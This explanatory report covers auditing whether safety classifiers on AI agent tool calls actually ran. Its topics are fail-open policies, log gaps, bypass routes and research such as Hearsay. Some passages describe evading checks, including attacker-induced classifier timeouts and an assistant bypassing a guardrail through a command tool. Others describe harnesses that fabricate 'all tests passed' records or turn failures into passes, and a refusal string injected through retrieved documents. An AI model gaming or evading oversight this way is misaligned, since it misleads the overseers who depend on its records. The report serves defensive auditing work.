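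With this design, a denied tool call gets no permission value, so the payment system cannot carry it out. But the denial covers only that attempt, so the staff member could reword the request a minute later and get the refund approved.

### Timestamps on both sides

B's alternative, the temporal route, uses independent timestamps. Suppose an outside service timestamps the classifier's decision at 14:05:00, which proves that the decision existed by then. An auditor also needs evidence that the payment did not happen before 14:05:00. The payment log gives 14:05:03, but the payment system recorded that time itself. B therefore accepts this route only if the payment system also gets an outside timestamp when it pays.

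The second timestamp does not prove when the payment happened. If the payment record has an outside timestamp of 14:05:04, a dishonest payment system could still have paid at 14:02 and requested the timestamp later. To rule this out, the record would have to include something the system could not have had at 14:02, such as the permission value.

Timestamps on both sides still protect against a wrong clock or someone rewriting the records later. They may be the best option if an outside payment firm will not change its software to require permissions, but the auditor then has to trust that firm to request its timestamps promptly.

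### When the classifier does not answer

Once payments depend on the classifier, a broken classifier stops them unless the system fails open, meaning that it allows calls when the check doesn't run. Suppose the company handles a million tool calls a day and the classifier returns a result for 99.9 per cent of them. The system lets the other 1,000 through unchecked if it fails open, or refuses them without a check if it fails closed.

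Suppose the classifier would correctly have denied 2 per cent of these calls. Of the 1,000, about 20 were harmful and 980 were harmless. Failing open costs less only if

20 × cost of a harmful call < 980 × cost of a needless refusal.

If a needless refusal costs £2 of staff time, failing open is cheaper than failing closed when a harmful call costs less than £98 on average. The average might be below £98 for searches in the company's files, but probably not for refunds or bulk deletions.

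This calculation assumes that failures affect calls at random. If an attacker makes the classifier time out on 500 harmful calls, and the other 500 failures are random, about 510 of the 1,000 calls are harmful. The break-even cost then falls from £98 to about £1.92. Failures can also come all at once, as when a classifier is down for 86 seconds, or 0.1 per cent of a day. Anyone who notices can send harmful requests during that time.

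Failing open is easier to defend when somebody can find and undo the action later. Gatekeeper, a program that enforces a company's rules on its computer systems, fails open by default. When its check is unavailable, it lets changes through and relies on a later audit to find the ones that broke a rule, according to Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed*. A later audit is enough for a forbidden setting, which an administrator can remove an hour later, but not for an email, which nobody can unsend. Failing open can also be right when refusal is dangerous, for instance if the assistant passes urgent messages to a doctor on call. For actions that are hard to reverse and can safely wait, the assistant should fail closed.

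Retrying reduces the problem under either policy. If failures are independent, a second attempt leaves about one of the 1,000 calls unanswered. An immediate retry would not help during an 86-second outage, so the assistant should hold the refund for a few minutes before trying again.

If the classifier still doesn't respond, its evaluation record should have the status "timed out" or "crashed" and an empty verdict. The rest of the log depends on the policy.

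| | Fail-open | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 calls | Go ahead unchecked | Do not go ahead |
| Outcome record | GENERATE, marked "failed open" | ERROR, with a reason code for the failure |
| Wrong verdict to record | "Allow" | "Deny" |
| Follow-up | The classifier scores the calls later, and a manager reviews any it would have denied | The assistant tells the requester that the check failed and offers a manager's review |

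If the company recorded the 1,000 blocked calls as denials, it would inflate the count of about 20,000 real ones by 5 per cent.

OpenAI's Guardrails library can cause the opposite mistake. By default, if a guardrail fails to run, the library lets the request continue and returns "tripwire_triggered=False", the same value it returns when a guardrail finds no violation. OpenAI calls this mode "fail-safe", although it fails open. A stricter mode raises an error instead. The library described in Mend's *Error handling* also fails open by default, but it sets a separate field, "execution_failed", to true, so a company that stores this field can find the unchecked requests.

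### How Kubernetes marks a check that failed open

Kubernetes is software that runs a company's programs across many computers. Its API server receives requests to change the system and can send them to an outside program, called an admission webhook, for approval. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* describes two policies for when a webhook returns an error or does not respond within the time limit, which is 10 seconds unless an administrator changes it. The API server rejects the request under the default policy, "Fail", and lets it continue under "Ignore".

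If a webhook fails open, the API server can add an extra labelled field, called an annotation, to the request's audit entry. For validating webhooks, which approve or reject a request without changing it, the field's name begins with "failed-open.validating.webhook". According to Kubernetes' *package validating* (2025), the field means that the connection to the webhook failed or the webhook returned an internal server error. For webhooks that can change a request, Kubernetes' *package mutating* documents an equivalent field whose name begins with "failed-open.mutation.webhook".

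An auditor could easily miss these fields, because Kubernetes' *Audit Annotations* lists neither. Kubernetes also counts these failures for each webhook, as Cloudera's *apiserver_admission_webhook_fail_open_count metric* documents. The count can alert an administrator to a problem, but only the audit entries identify the requests that went through.

A missing failed-open field doesn't prove that a webhook approved the request. The API server writes an annotation each time it calls a mutating webhook, even if the webhook changed nothing. The guide describes no such annotation for a validating webhook's approval. An audit entry with no annotation for a validating webhook could therefore mean that the webhook approved the request or that the API server never called it.

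Kubernetes also separates rejections on the merits from failures, at least in its totals. In its sample figures, one webhook rejected 13 requests on their merits, while two others caused one rejection each by failing. The distinction is less clear for rules that the API server evaluates itself, because Kubernetes uses the same annotation when a request breaks a rule and when a rule configured to fail closed has an error.

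### When the log itself fails

A classifier can work correctly while a full disk prevents the system from saving its verdict. The company then has to decide whether to issue the refund without a record.

ai-tool-guard's *Complete Audit Trail*, an example for a software library that checks AI tool calls, lets the program continue. If the log write fails, the code catches the error and prints it to the console with the record's identifier. A comment explains that "Audit failures must never crash the application." For an ordinary approval, the tool's name and the verdict then survive only in a separate monitoring system, if that is working. The example's search function also skips damaged lines without warning, so a half-written entry would disappear from the results. The page's compliance checklist nevertheless lists "Every tool call is logged" as a requirement that the design meets.

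He and Yu take the opposite position, that missing evidence "is an authorization failure". On this view, an action without a complete record was never properly authorised, even if every evaluator would have approved it.

The case for continuing when logging fails is that a fault in the logger should not take down the whole service. Red Hat's *Kube API Server Crashes on Audit Log Event* describes a bug in which webhook failures could crash a Kubernetes API server while it was writing an audit entry. In one large production system, the crashes sent a flood of requests to the remaining servers, which sometimes crashed too. The bug, which Red Hat fixed, was a programming error and not a policy of refusing unlogged requests, but it shows how much damage a logging fault can do.

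Stopping when the log fails prevents an attacker from disabling the log and then acting without leaving a trace. HashiCorp's *Audit devices* gives this reason for the design of Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys. Vault does not answer requests if none of its logging destinations can record them. However, this means a network outage can stop Vault from responding until it can write to its log again, as HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* explains.

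The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because a program can refuse a refund without crashing. The company could save the decision record first and release the permission value only after the write succeeds, which adds a short delay to every refund. If the disk is full, refunds wait while the assistant continues to answer questions. A failed write should never turn a denial into an approval, so the system should keep blocking denied calls and store their records elsewhere until the log works again.

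He and Yu's published procedure assembles the complete evidence record after the action, when a failed write can reveal a violation but can't prevent it. Their prototype also saves parts of the record separately, including the evaluators' approvals and the issuing of credentials. A company could require those writes to succeed before it allows the action. The outcome can't be recorded until the action is over, so if that write fails, the log has an ATTEMPT and a permission but no outcome.

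Kubernetes' *Auditing* describes three logging modes that administrators can choose from. "Batch" holds entries in memory and drops new ones if they arrive faster than the server can store them. "Blocking" makes each response wait for the log. "Blocking-strict" does the same, and rejects a request if logging fails when the request first arrives. The default is "blocking" for a log file and "batch" for a remote log.

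The sample logging policy on the same page stops the server from recording requests on arrival. If an administrator combined that policy with the strict mode, "blocking-strict", the server would have no arrival entry to write, so a full disk would not cause it to reject any requests.

### Actions that never reach the check

A check governs only the actions sent to it. If an old script has its own password for the payment system, it can issue refunds without going through the classifier. He and Yu assume that their system intercepts every action. The company can close many of these routes by making the payment system require a permission value for every refund and cancelling any password that works without one. Refunds through a second payment provider that lacks this rule could still bypass the check.

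Requests can also bypass a webhook that is working normally. Kubernetes lets an administrator limit a webhook to objects with certain labels, but users may then be able to skip the check by changing the labels. An upgrade can have the same effect. Kubernetes 1.16 removed an old interface for managing programs, and a webhook registered only for that interface does not receive requests made through its replacement. The webhook has not failed in either case, so the audit log has no failed-open mark.

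AI toolkits can have similar gaps. According to Arcjet, which sells a competing product, the tool guardrails in OpenAI's guide apply mainly to functions the developer defines. They don't cover several built-in tools, including one that runs commands on a computer. If a company put a guardrail on its own "delete file" function but also gave its assistant the command tool, the assistant could bypass the guardrail by deleting the file with a command.

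## Testing whether the record is complete

Signatures and hash chains protect only the entries in the log. If the assistant deletes a file without going through the classifier, the log of verdicts will have no entry for that deletion but will still pass verification.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents and lists completeness as a non-goal. The recorder protects the events it receives but does not guarantee that every event reaches it.

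### Gaps in the middle of a log

A simple first test is to check the log for gaps in its sequence numbers. Suppose a gateway numbers each tool call in order as it arrives. If the log has entries for calls 4415, 4416 and 4418, the entry for call 4417 is missing. The auditor can't tell from the gap what the entry contained but can look for call 4417 in other systems.

Gaps in the sequence numbers reveal missing entries only if the gateway assigns each number before anything can go wrong. If the logger numbers entries as it writes them, the next event takes the number a missing event would have had, and the series has no gap. The component that writes the ATTEMPT should therefore assign the number, and every later record about the call should include it. A call that never reaches the gateway still gets no number, so it leaves no gap.

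A gap can also appear when nobody has deleted an entry. A database can use up a number when it starts a write and then abandons it. Servers that share one series can record their numbers out of order, so each server should have its own.

Someone who deletes an entry could hide the gap by renumbering the entries after it. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), a paper on AI agents that run in loops, uses keyed hashes to prevent outsiders from doing this. Each hash is computed with a secret key from the entry, its position in the log and the previous hash. Outsiders can't produce valid hashes for the renumbered entries without the key, but the operator, who holds the key, can. An auditor who doesn't trust the operator therefore needs a copy of an earlier hash that the operator can't change.

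### Entries missing from the end

Deleting the newest entries from a hash chain doesn't break any links, because no remaining entry refers to them. Suppose a chain has 5,000 entries and somebody deletes the last 40. Entry 4,960 still contains the correct hash of entry 4,959, and so on back to the start. The entry numbers also run from 1 to 4,960 without a gap, so the shortened log passes verification.

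*PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) reports a weakness in the log verification of its own prototype, which filters what an AI assistant sees on a shared screen. The verification function detects edited or reordered entries, but it accepts a log whose final entries are missing. It also accepts an empty list, so an operator who deleted the entire log would pass the check.

Detecting deleted log entries was a problem before AI agents existed. Many secure logs change their key after every entry, so an intruder who steals the current key can't forge earlier entries. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) points out that the intruder can still delete entries from the end of the log. One remedy is to store an additional keyed hash that covers all the entries together.

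Another remedy is for the company to give an outside party a checkpoint, which states the number of entries in the log and its latest hash. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) uses this method for small networked devices. If the checkpoint records 5,000 entries and the company later supplies 4,960, the verifier knows some are missing.

A checkpoint doesn't protect anything written after it. If the last one dates from 14:00, when the log had 4,900 entries, the company could delete the 40 entries written since then without contradicting it. The interval between checkpoints therefore limits how much can disappear. In *Safety Does Not Compose*, that interval is one pass through the agent's loop. With daily checkpoints, a company could lose a day of refund records.

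Logs also need checkpoints for periods when nothing happens, so that a reader can tell these periods from ones whose records are missing. CloudTrail, Amazon's log of activity in a customer's cloud account, produces a signed file called a digest every hour. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, each digest lists that hour's log files with their hashes and includes the previous digest's signature. If there was no activity, CloudTrail still delivers a digest, with an empty list.

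If somebody switches this validation off, CloudTrail makes no digests for the log files delivered while it is off. When validation resumes, the first new digest has blank fields where the reference to the previous digest should be. A digest can also be missing because of a delivery fault, and AWS warns that this can make the chain look broken until CloudTrail resends the missing files.

The company could do the same for its classifier by signing a statement every hour with the first and last entry numbers, or with a count of zero if there were no entries. The auditor would then know that they had every entry the logger wrote, but not whether the logger had written an entry for every call.

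### Fixing the claim before reading the records

What counts as a complete record depends on the claim the auditor wants to check. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable only if somebody has specified four things before reaching a verdict:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
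- the rule for deciding

The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test regardless of what the logs contain. The method comes from professional assurance work, in which an accountant checks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before accepting the job. Setting the four elements early also stops the company from narrowing the claim once it knows which records are missing.

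The decision rule has three possible results. The claim is "contradicted" if the records show that at least one covered action broke the policy. It is "supported" if there is evidence that the records captured every covered action and each one complied. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

Suppose the company claims that its assistant's actions are all safety-checked. An auditor could turn this into a claim about March.

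| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Version 12 of the classifier, identified by its hash, must return a verdict on each tool call before the call runs |
| Actions and period | Every tool call by the assistant that ran from 1 to 31 March |
| Records and writers | The gateway's log of calls that ran, written by an IT team that doesn't run the assistant, and the check's log, written by the outside firm that hosts the classifier |
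| Decision rule | One call without a version 12 verdict contradicts the claim if the check's log is complete for that time. Support requires a matching verdict for every call and evidence that no call avoided the gateway |

The claim is narrower than the company's original statement. It covers only whether version 12 returned a verdict. The verdict could have been wrong, and the gateway may not have enforced it, so an advisory deployment that enforced no denials could still satisfy the claim. A company that wants to claim more has to include the additional requirements in the policy row.

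### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves that the assistant's own log could never support the March claim, no matter how well the company protected it. In the proof, a decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

Suppose the auditor has only the log that the assistant's team writes, and it contains two refunds, both with verdicts. Two histories fit it:

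1. In the first, the assistant issued those two refunds and no others. The claim is true.
2. In the second, the assistant also issued a third refund, which the classifier never examined and the team's software never logged. The claim is false.

The log is identical in both histories, so any rule that uses only the log must return the same answer for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule of this kind can only return "undecidable", a result called the two-worlds lemma.

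The coverage corollary extends the lemma to any claim of this kind. Suppose that, whatever happened in March, the assistant could have made one more unscreened call without changing any independent record that the auditor reads. Then no sound rule can return "supported" from these records. If the claim is false, "supported" is wrong. If the claim is true, the same history with one extra unscreened call, which the assistant's team leaves out of its log, would make the claim false without changing the records, so the lemma applies.

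Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the team's entries don't help, because the extra call changes none of them. The auditor needs a second record of the same actions, kept by a component that the audited party does not control. If every call has to pass through the gateway, the third refund would appear in the gateway's log, and the two histories would no longer look alike.

Contradicting the claim that every refund in March was checked takes less evidence than supporting it. If the gateway shows that a refund ran, and the check's log is complete for that hour but has no verdict for that refund, that is enough to contradict the claim, even if the rest of March's records are incomplete.

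These proofs are short and depend mostly on their assumptions. Zhao assumes that independent writers are accurate, that the audited party can't alter their records, and that the audited party may leave out actions but never invents them. In the model, a different team in the same company also counts as independent. An auditor who suspects the whole company should ask for a record from outside it, such as the bank's list of payments.

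A company could also benefit from an "undecidable" verdict after losing its logs, since its claims are hard to contradict without records. Zhao would have the auditor report the loss as a separate record-keeping failure, but leaves open who should bear the uncertainty. A customer could settle this with a contract that treats "undecidable" as a failed audit, much as Kroll and colleagues would assume the worst about a missing policy file. Nobody has yet measured how well the method works, and Zhao acknowledges not having tested it. The worked example uses invented records.

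### Matching the gateway's log with the check's log

The auditor of the March claim matches the two logs in both directions, using each call's number and hash. The assistant attempted 1,000 calls a day and 20 were denied, so 30,380 of March's 31,000 attempted calls ran. In one direction, the auditor takes each call that ran from the gateway's log and looks it up in the check's log.

| In the check's log | Calls | Finding |
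|---|---|---|
| Verdict from version 12 before the call ran | 30,371 | Complies |
| Verdict from version 11 only, log complete for that hour | 6 | Violates the policy |
| No verdict, log complete for that hour | 1 | Violates the policy |
| No verdict, log lost for that hour | 2 | Undecidable |

The seven violations contradict the claim, and any one of them would have been enough. If those seven calls had complied, the result would have been "undecidable" because of the two calls in the lost hour. The auditor can use the log's sequence numbers and hourly statements to distinguish a lost hour from an hour in which the classifier ran and skipped a call.

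The auditor then starts from the check's log and looks for each "allow" in the gateway's log. Suppose 12 approved calls have no entry there. The assistant may have abandoned them, or their permissions may have expired. But the gateway may also have lost the entries, or the calls may have run by another route. In either of the last two cases, the gateway's log would be incomplete and could no longer support the claim. The auditor would next compare the approved refunds among the 12 with the bank's payments.

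The second direction also turns up denied calls that ran anyway, which don't contradict the March claim because the classifier did screen them.

Both writers have to be independent of the assistant's team. If the team wrote the check's log, it could enter verdicts for calls that the classifier never saw. Zhao proves that if only the audited party records human approvals, no sound rule can return "supported". The same reasoning applies to a classifier's verdicts.

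The gateway also has to record who made each call. In Zhao's hypothetical case, an agent's log has a valid signature and lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the account. The auditor can't tell which, so that email stays undecidable until a record identifies the sender.

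Even a complete log can reach the auditor with entries missing. *Notarized Agents* (2026), which proposes signed receipts for agents' actions, notes that someone who queries a log for receipts can't tell whether the operator left out any matches. It gives three remedies. The log can sign a statement that the results are complete as of a given log size. The reader can download the whole log and search it. Or every receipt can be sent to several independent logs and the reader can query them all, so that a receipt withheld from one log's results can still be found in another's. For the March claim, the auditor should take the whole month's log from each writer and filter it themselves.

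### An experiment with a second writer

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied harnesses, the software that calls tools on a model's behalf and usually writes the record of what happened, and tested how much a second writer adds. The researchers first examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. The best three kept an append-only log that the framework itself wrote.

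The researchers then ran five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, each for at most seven minutes. They kept a ledger outside the harness, with two sources. One was a proxy, a program that all traffic to the model had to pass through, which recorded every request and reply. The other recorded every process that started and every file that changed.

They compared the ledger with the harness's record mechanically. Anything found only in the ledger was an omission, and anything found only in the record was a fabrication or a changed passage.

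In the test most relevant to hash chains, Dai and colleagues modified a harness called aider so that it wrote false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's first reply. In another 14 it added a paragraph, not written by the model, claiming that every test passed. Aider's record had its own hash chain, which verified in all 28 runs, but comparing the record with the ledger exposed the falsification every time. Zhao cites this result as evidence that integrity and completeness are separate.

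As expected, false entries in the 28 runs passed verification as easily as true ones, because aider computed its chain from whatever it wrote. The researchers caused every fault, so the runs don't measure how often real harnesses write false records.

The ledger also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent refused the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. It also refused, and failed to record, replies in which a call included an argument it didn't accept. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records, and these were spread across 19 runs. The model received each refusal, but a person reading the saved record later could not tell that any had occurred.

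Careful reading is a poor substitute for the comparison. Dai and colleagues asked two language models whether aider's records were faithful accounts, and neither model could tell records with a missing reply from honest ones. One model called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. The other called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, but also called 11 of 14 honest ones unfaithful.

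The comparison did much better on records that nobody had used to write its rules. On 115 altered records from runs with a second model, it found 109 of the alterations, including 43 of 44 omissions. The rules need exemptions for text that harnesses legitimately write but never send to the model, such as a final tool result. With the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, the comparison wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. After they read those records and added more exemptions, it flagged one.

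The researchers therefore fixed all the rules before running three of the harnesses with GPT-5.5. The comparison then found 64 of 66 alterations. Among the 84 unaltered records, its search for fabrications flagged none, and its search for omissions flagged 15, all for calls that SWE-agent had actually dropped. This is the best evidence in the paper, because nobody could adjust the rules to fit the results.

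A model with access to the rules and the ledger tried to add one undetected fabrication to each of 50 records. The rules caught all 15 fabrications that used new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence, because they checked only whether the sentence had occurred. A stricter version that counted each genuine sentence only once caught all 50 attempts in a second round. It also flagged 2 of 21 honest records from another harness that the original rules had passed.

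Where the second writer sits matters as much as whether it is independent. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the record. The half of the ledger that logged model traffic then contained the same false result as the record. The other half had stored the test program's exit code, which shows whether the program succeeded, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs in which a test had failed.

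If the classifier ran inside the harness's own process, neither half of the Hearsay ledger would record its verdicts, since a verdict would be neither model traffic nor a new process. The company would therefore need second writers where calls reach the classifier and where they reach the payment system.

The operator who runs the ledger could also rewrite it. To test for this, the researchers compared the ledger with the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every call matched exactly. The company's auditor could likewise ask the classifier's host or the bank for its copies.

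### Sending known test inputs

Matching the check's log with the gateway's log tests only the records of calls that ran, because a denied call never reaches the gateway. If the check's log had lost 30 of March's 620 denials, every call in the gateway's log would still have a matching verdict. A second logger that counts requests before they reach the classifier would reveal the loss, as would a set of test inputs.

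A probe is a test request that follows the same path as real requests and whose correct verdict the auditor already knows. A well-known example is the harmless file that antivirus scanners flag as a virus by convention. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* once gave developers a string that made the company's service return a refusal, so they could test how their programs handled one. Refusing a fixed string is weak evidence that a classifier would recognise a harmful request, so an auditor's probes should resemble the requests the classifier is meant to stop.

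Attackers can also exploit a public test input. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, describes how anyone who could get Anthropic's test string into a prompt, for instance through a document the assistant retrieved, could halt the application. If the string stayed in the conversation's history, every later request failed too. By May 2026 Anthropic had changed its service so the string no longer worked. Auditors should keep their test inputs private and replace them often.

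Each blocked probe should leave an ATTEMPT, a "deny" from the classifier and a DENY outcome. If the classifier blocks all 300 of an auditor's probes but the log has only 297 denials, three refusals were not fully recorded. The auditor must look for the refusal itself, because it may not look like an error. Anthropic now warns developers that its refusals arrive with the ordinary success code, so a monitor that counts only errors will miss them.

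### What a run of blocked probes can establish

Suppose that a working classifier always blocks the probes, and that an unknown share p of the traffic goes unscreened. If the auditor places a probe at random in the traffic, it meets a working classifier with probability 1 − p. The probability that all of n probes are blocked is then

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate p, the auditor sets the probability of no failures in n probes, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05 and solves for p. For 300 probes, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1 per cent. A shortcut for a run without failures is 3/n, which also gives 1 per cent.

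The bound means that if more than 1 per cent of the traffic had been unscreened, the chance of 300 probes in a row being blocked would have been less than one in twenty. It doesn't mean that 1 per cent was unscreened, or that the classifier screened everything.

| Probes, all blocked | 95% upper bound on the unscreened share | Chance of missing a 1% gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.74 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.37 |
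| 300 | 1.0% | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.00004 |

If 1 per cent of the traffic is unscreened, a hundred probes will miss it more than a third of the time.

Bursts of denials weaken inference from a denial-only log, but they don't affect this calculation. The auditor chooses where each probe goes, so the result holds even if all the unscreened calls happened in one afternoon. The placement has to be random, because an engineer who knew that probes arrived on the hour could switch the classifier off between them.

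The auditor also has to choose whether to sample by time or by calls. Probes sent at random times measure the share of time without protection, which understates the share of unprotected calls if the classifier fails mainly when it is busy. To estimate the share of unprotected calls, the auditor can pick real calls at random and send a probe right after each one. In March, 300 probes would come to about one for every 100 calls.

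The auditor also needs to test the assumption that a working classifier always blocks the probes. If it blocks 99 per cent of them, about three of the 300 will get through even when nothing is wrong. The auditor can run the probes on a test copy first and keep those that score far above the threshold. If a probe still gets through, the evaluation record helps to explain why. An "allow" with a score of 0.75 means that the classifier scored the probe too low, while the absence of a record suggests that the probe never reached the classifier.

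### What probes miss

A probe tests only the route it takes. In the earlier example, 500 of 10,000 calls went unchecked, all for one type of refund. If the auditor had sent every probe as an email, the classifier would have blocked them all and the auditor would have missed the fault. Spreading 100 probes across the traffic, in proportion to the volume of each type of call, would have reduced the chance of missing it to 0.6 per cent.

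Spreading probes in proportion to traffic still tests rare but dangerous calls poorly. If bulk deletions make up 0.1 per cent of the traffic, 300 probes have a 74 per cent chance of including none. For a 1 per cent bound on each of five routes, the auditor needs 300 probes on each, or 1,500 in all. Probes also can't find a route the auditor doesn't know about, such as an old script with its own password.

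The system may also treat probes differently from real requests. If all 300 probes come from one test account, a dishonest operator could run the classifier only for that account, and it would block them all. An honest operator can cause the same problem by accident, for example if test accounts still use last month's settings. The auditor should therefore send probes through ordinary accounts, at ordinary times and in varied wording.

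Probes must also be safe to execute, because any probe the classifier misses will run. A test refund has to go to a bank account the company owns, and a test deletion has to target a folder nobody needs. These details make probes easier to recognise, so the auditor should use several such accounts and folders and change them regularly.

A company that runs its own probes could send 1,000 and report only the 300 that its classifier blocked. To prevent this, it can hash the full list of probes with a nonce and timestamp the hash before sending any, as it would for a policy. When it later reveals the list and nonce, the auditor can look up every probe, including those that got through.

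A run of blocked probes can't settle a dispute about one refund, and neither can a normal number of denials. Even after 300 blocked probes, the 95 per cent bound means that up to about 300 of the 30,380 calls that ran in March could have gone unscreened. The auditor therefore has to find the classifier's verdict on the disputed refund and match it with the gateway's entry.

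## Showing auditors and regulators that the check ran

A customer's auditor can ask for whatever records the contract allows, but a regulator can demand only what the law requires. The EU AI Act lets the company that builds the system decide much of what to log.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. According to Zhao, the requirement starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as medical devices.

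Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that Annex III includes biometric identification, education, migration management and recruitment. An assistant that only issues refunds is probably not high-risk. If the company also used it to filter job applications, Article 12 would apply to that use.

The article does not mention denials or skipped checks. It sets out purposes that the logs must serve, which VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by a German electrical engineering association, summarises:

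- identifying situations in which the system may become a risk, or in which somebody has substantially modified it
- helping the provider, which develops the system, monitor it after release
- helping the deployer, which uses the system, monitor its operation

Whether a company has to log a non-event depends on how it reads these purposes. A switched-off classifier fits the first purpose well, since the system may now do harm that the classifier would have prevented. A single correct denial fits less well because the system worked and nothing harmful happened, so a company could argue that such denials are irrelevant to risk. A regulator could answer that a sudden change in their number is an early sign of a fault or an attack, and that detecting the change requires the individual records. The duty doesn't apply yet, so no regulator has had to settle the point.

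Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as comparing the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The log must include the start and end of each period of use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The minimum covers input data only for searches that found a match, so if the police suspect that the system missed a wanted person, they can't use a minimal log to check whether it ever examined that person's face.

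Punzi and colleagues also point out that when a company builds a high-risk system on another firm's model, the company is responsible for compliance, even if the other firm doesn't give it the technical information it needs. The same problem arises with a hosted classifier. If the vendor doesn't report whether each check finished, the company can't log it, so the company should settle this in the contract.

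### Two standards for AI logs

European and international standards bodies are writing more detailed rules. When the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements.

The European draft, prEN 18229-1, is the first part of the *AI trustworthiness framework* from CEN, the European Committee for Standardization. CEN opened the draft to comments from its national members on 28 May 2026 and lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date. That would be six months before Article 12 first applies.

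The draft usefully defines an event to include "an expected change of circumstances or of states which does not occur". An expected verdict that never arrives is therefore an event under the draft, though it hardly fits NIST's "observable occurrence". The definition only determines what a company can log as an event, and the provider still has to decide which events matter.

The draft's definition of traceability is a better argument for logging skipped checks. Under a note to that definition, an authority must be able to verify from the logs that the system was operating in conformity with the version on the market. If that version included a classifier, a log that doesn't show whether the classifier ran probably wouldn't meet this requirement.

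The draft defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", so a company that claims integrity in this sense is claiming much more than an unbroken hash chain.

Clause 5.5 of the draft sets out the events to log, but the free sample ends before that clause. The clause's headings cover hazardous situations, substantial modifications, monitoring after release and monitoring by the deployer. None mentions denials or skipped checks, so a company would have to buy the draft to find out whether the text does.

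The international standard is ISO/IEC 24970. According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), it supplies the technical groundwork, and the European standard connects that groundwork to the AI Act. In June 2026, ISO's *Artificial intelligence* page listed ISO/IEC 24970 as "under publication", with up to seven weeks of production steps left. The European edition is due on 14 June 2027, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), which also reproduces part of the 2025 draft.

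That draft comes closer to covering refusals. Its contents page lists "user request" and "user request outcome" among the triggers for a log entry, and a refusal is one outcome of a request. The two triggers resemble Kamimura's pair of an ATTEMPT and an outcome. According to VDE's summary, the information to log about an error includes the failed operation, any retries and any fallback. If the company treats a classifier timeout as an error, the entry should show that the system failed open.

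A classifier that never started raises no error, so it would not trigger this entry. The draft also has companies select events according to risk, which lets them omit some. But they must explain and justify their criteria in the technical documentation, and specify what the system does if log memory runs out. An auditor should ask for that document first, because it shows which entries are missing by the company's choice.

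### Drafts from the IETF

The proposals by B, Kamimura and Farley are individual Internet-Drafts. Anyone can submit one, and it expires after six months unless the author renews it. The IETF does not endorse these drafts. An IETF working group can adopt one, but it is still a work in progress.

One adopted draft, AIMS, covers how AI agents identify themselves and get permission to act. Zhao examined its first version, which requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields, including the action that the agent requested. The fields don't include the details that determine the action's effect, so a company could meet the minimum by recording that the assistant asked to send an email, without recording to whom.

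*Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Gomes Marques, 2026) adapts Farley's receipts to Article 12 and to several other European and American rules. The profile, also an individual draft, makes several of Farley's optional fields mandatory, including a machine-readable reason code for every denial and a hash of the policy. For high-risk systems, it also makes the sandbox state mandatory. A company whose receipts consistently record the sandbox as "disabled" should treat that as a finding in its risk documentation.

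The profile also has a decision value for unchecked actions, "observation", which means that the system signed a record of an action without evaluating any policy. Gomes Marques presents it as the honest alternative to writing "allow" when no policy matched. In the example of the 500 unchecked refunds, the log would have 500 observations, which a reader could find with one search.

However, a system that hasn't evaluated a policy is also allowed to issue no receipt, so a company can follow the profile and still leave out those 500 refunds. "Observation" also gives no reason, so a crashed classifier looks the same as one that an engineer switched off. The profile has an optional list for the result and version of each content scanner that ran. Requiring that list, and adding a status for each scanner that didn't run, would bring the profile close to a full set of evaluation records.

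The match between the profile and the law is Gomes Marques's own interpretation. A company that follows the profile gets no presumption that it complies with Article 12.

### What a transparency service can prove

If the company keeps its receipts on its own servers, outsiders have only the company's word for when it wrote them. It can fix this by registering them with a transparency service, an outside log that anyone with access can check. The IETF published an architecture for such services in June 2026 as RFC 9943, usually called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). RFC 9943 is a Proposed Standard with IETF consensus, which none of the drafts has.

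Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, wrote it mainly for software suppliers, but a company could register a denial in the same way:

1. The company signs a statement, in this case the denial record. If the record is sensitive, the statement can contain only its hash.
2. The service verifies the signature and applies its own rules for accepting statements, which it must also register in its log.
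3. The service adds the statement to an append-only log.
4. The service returns a receipt, a signed proof that the statement is in the log.

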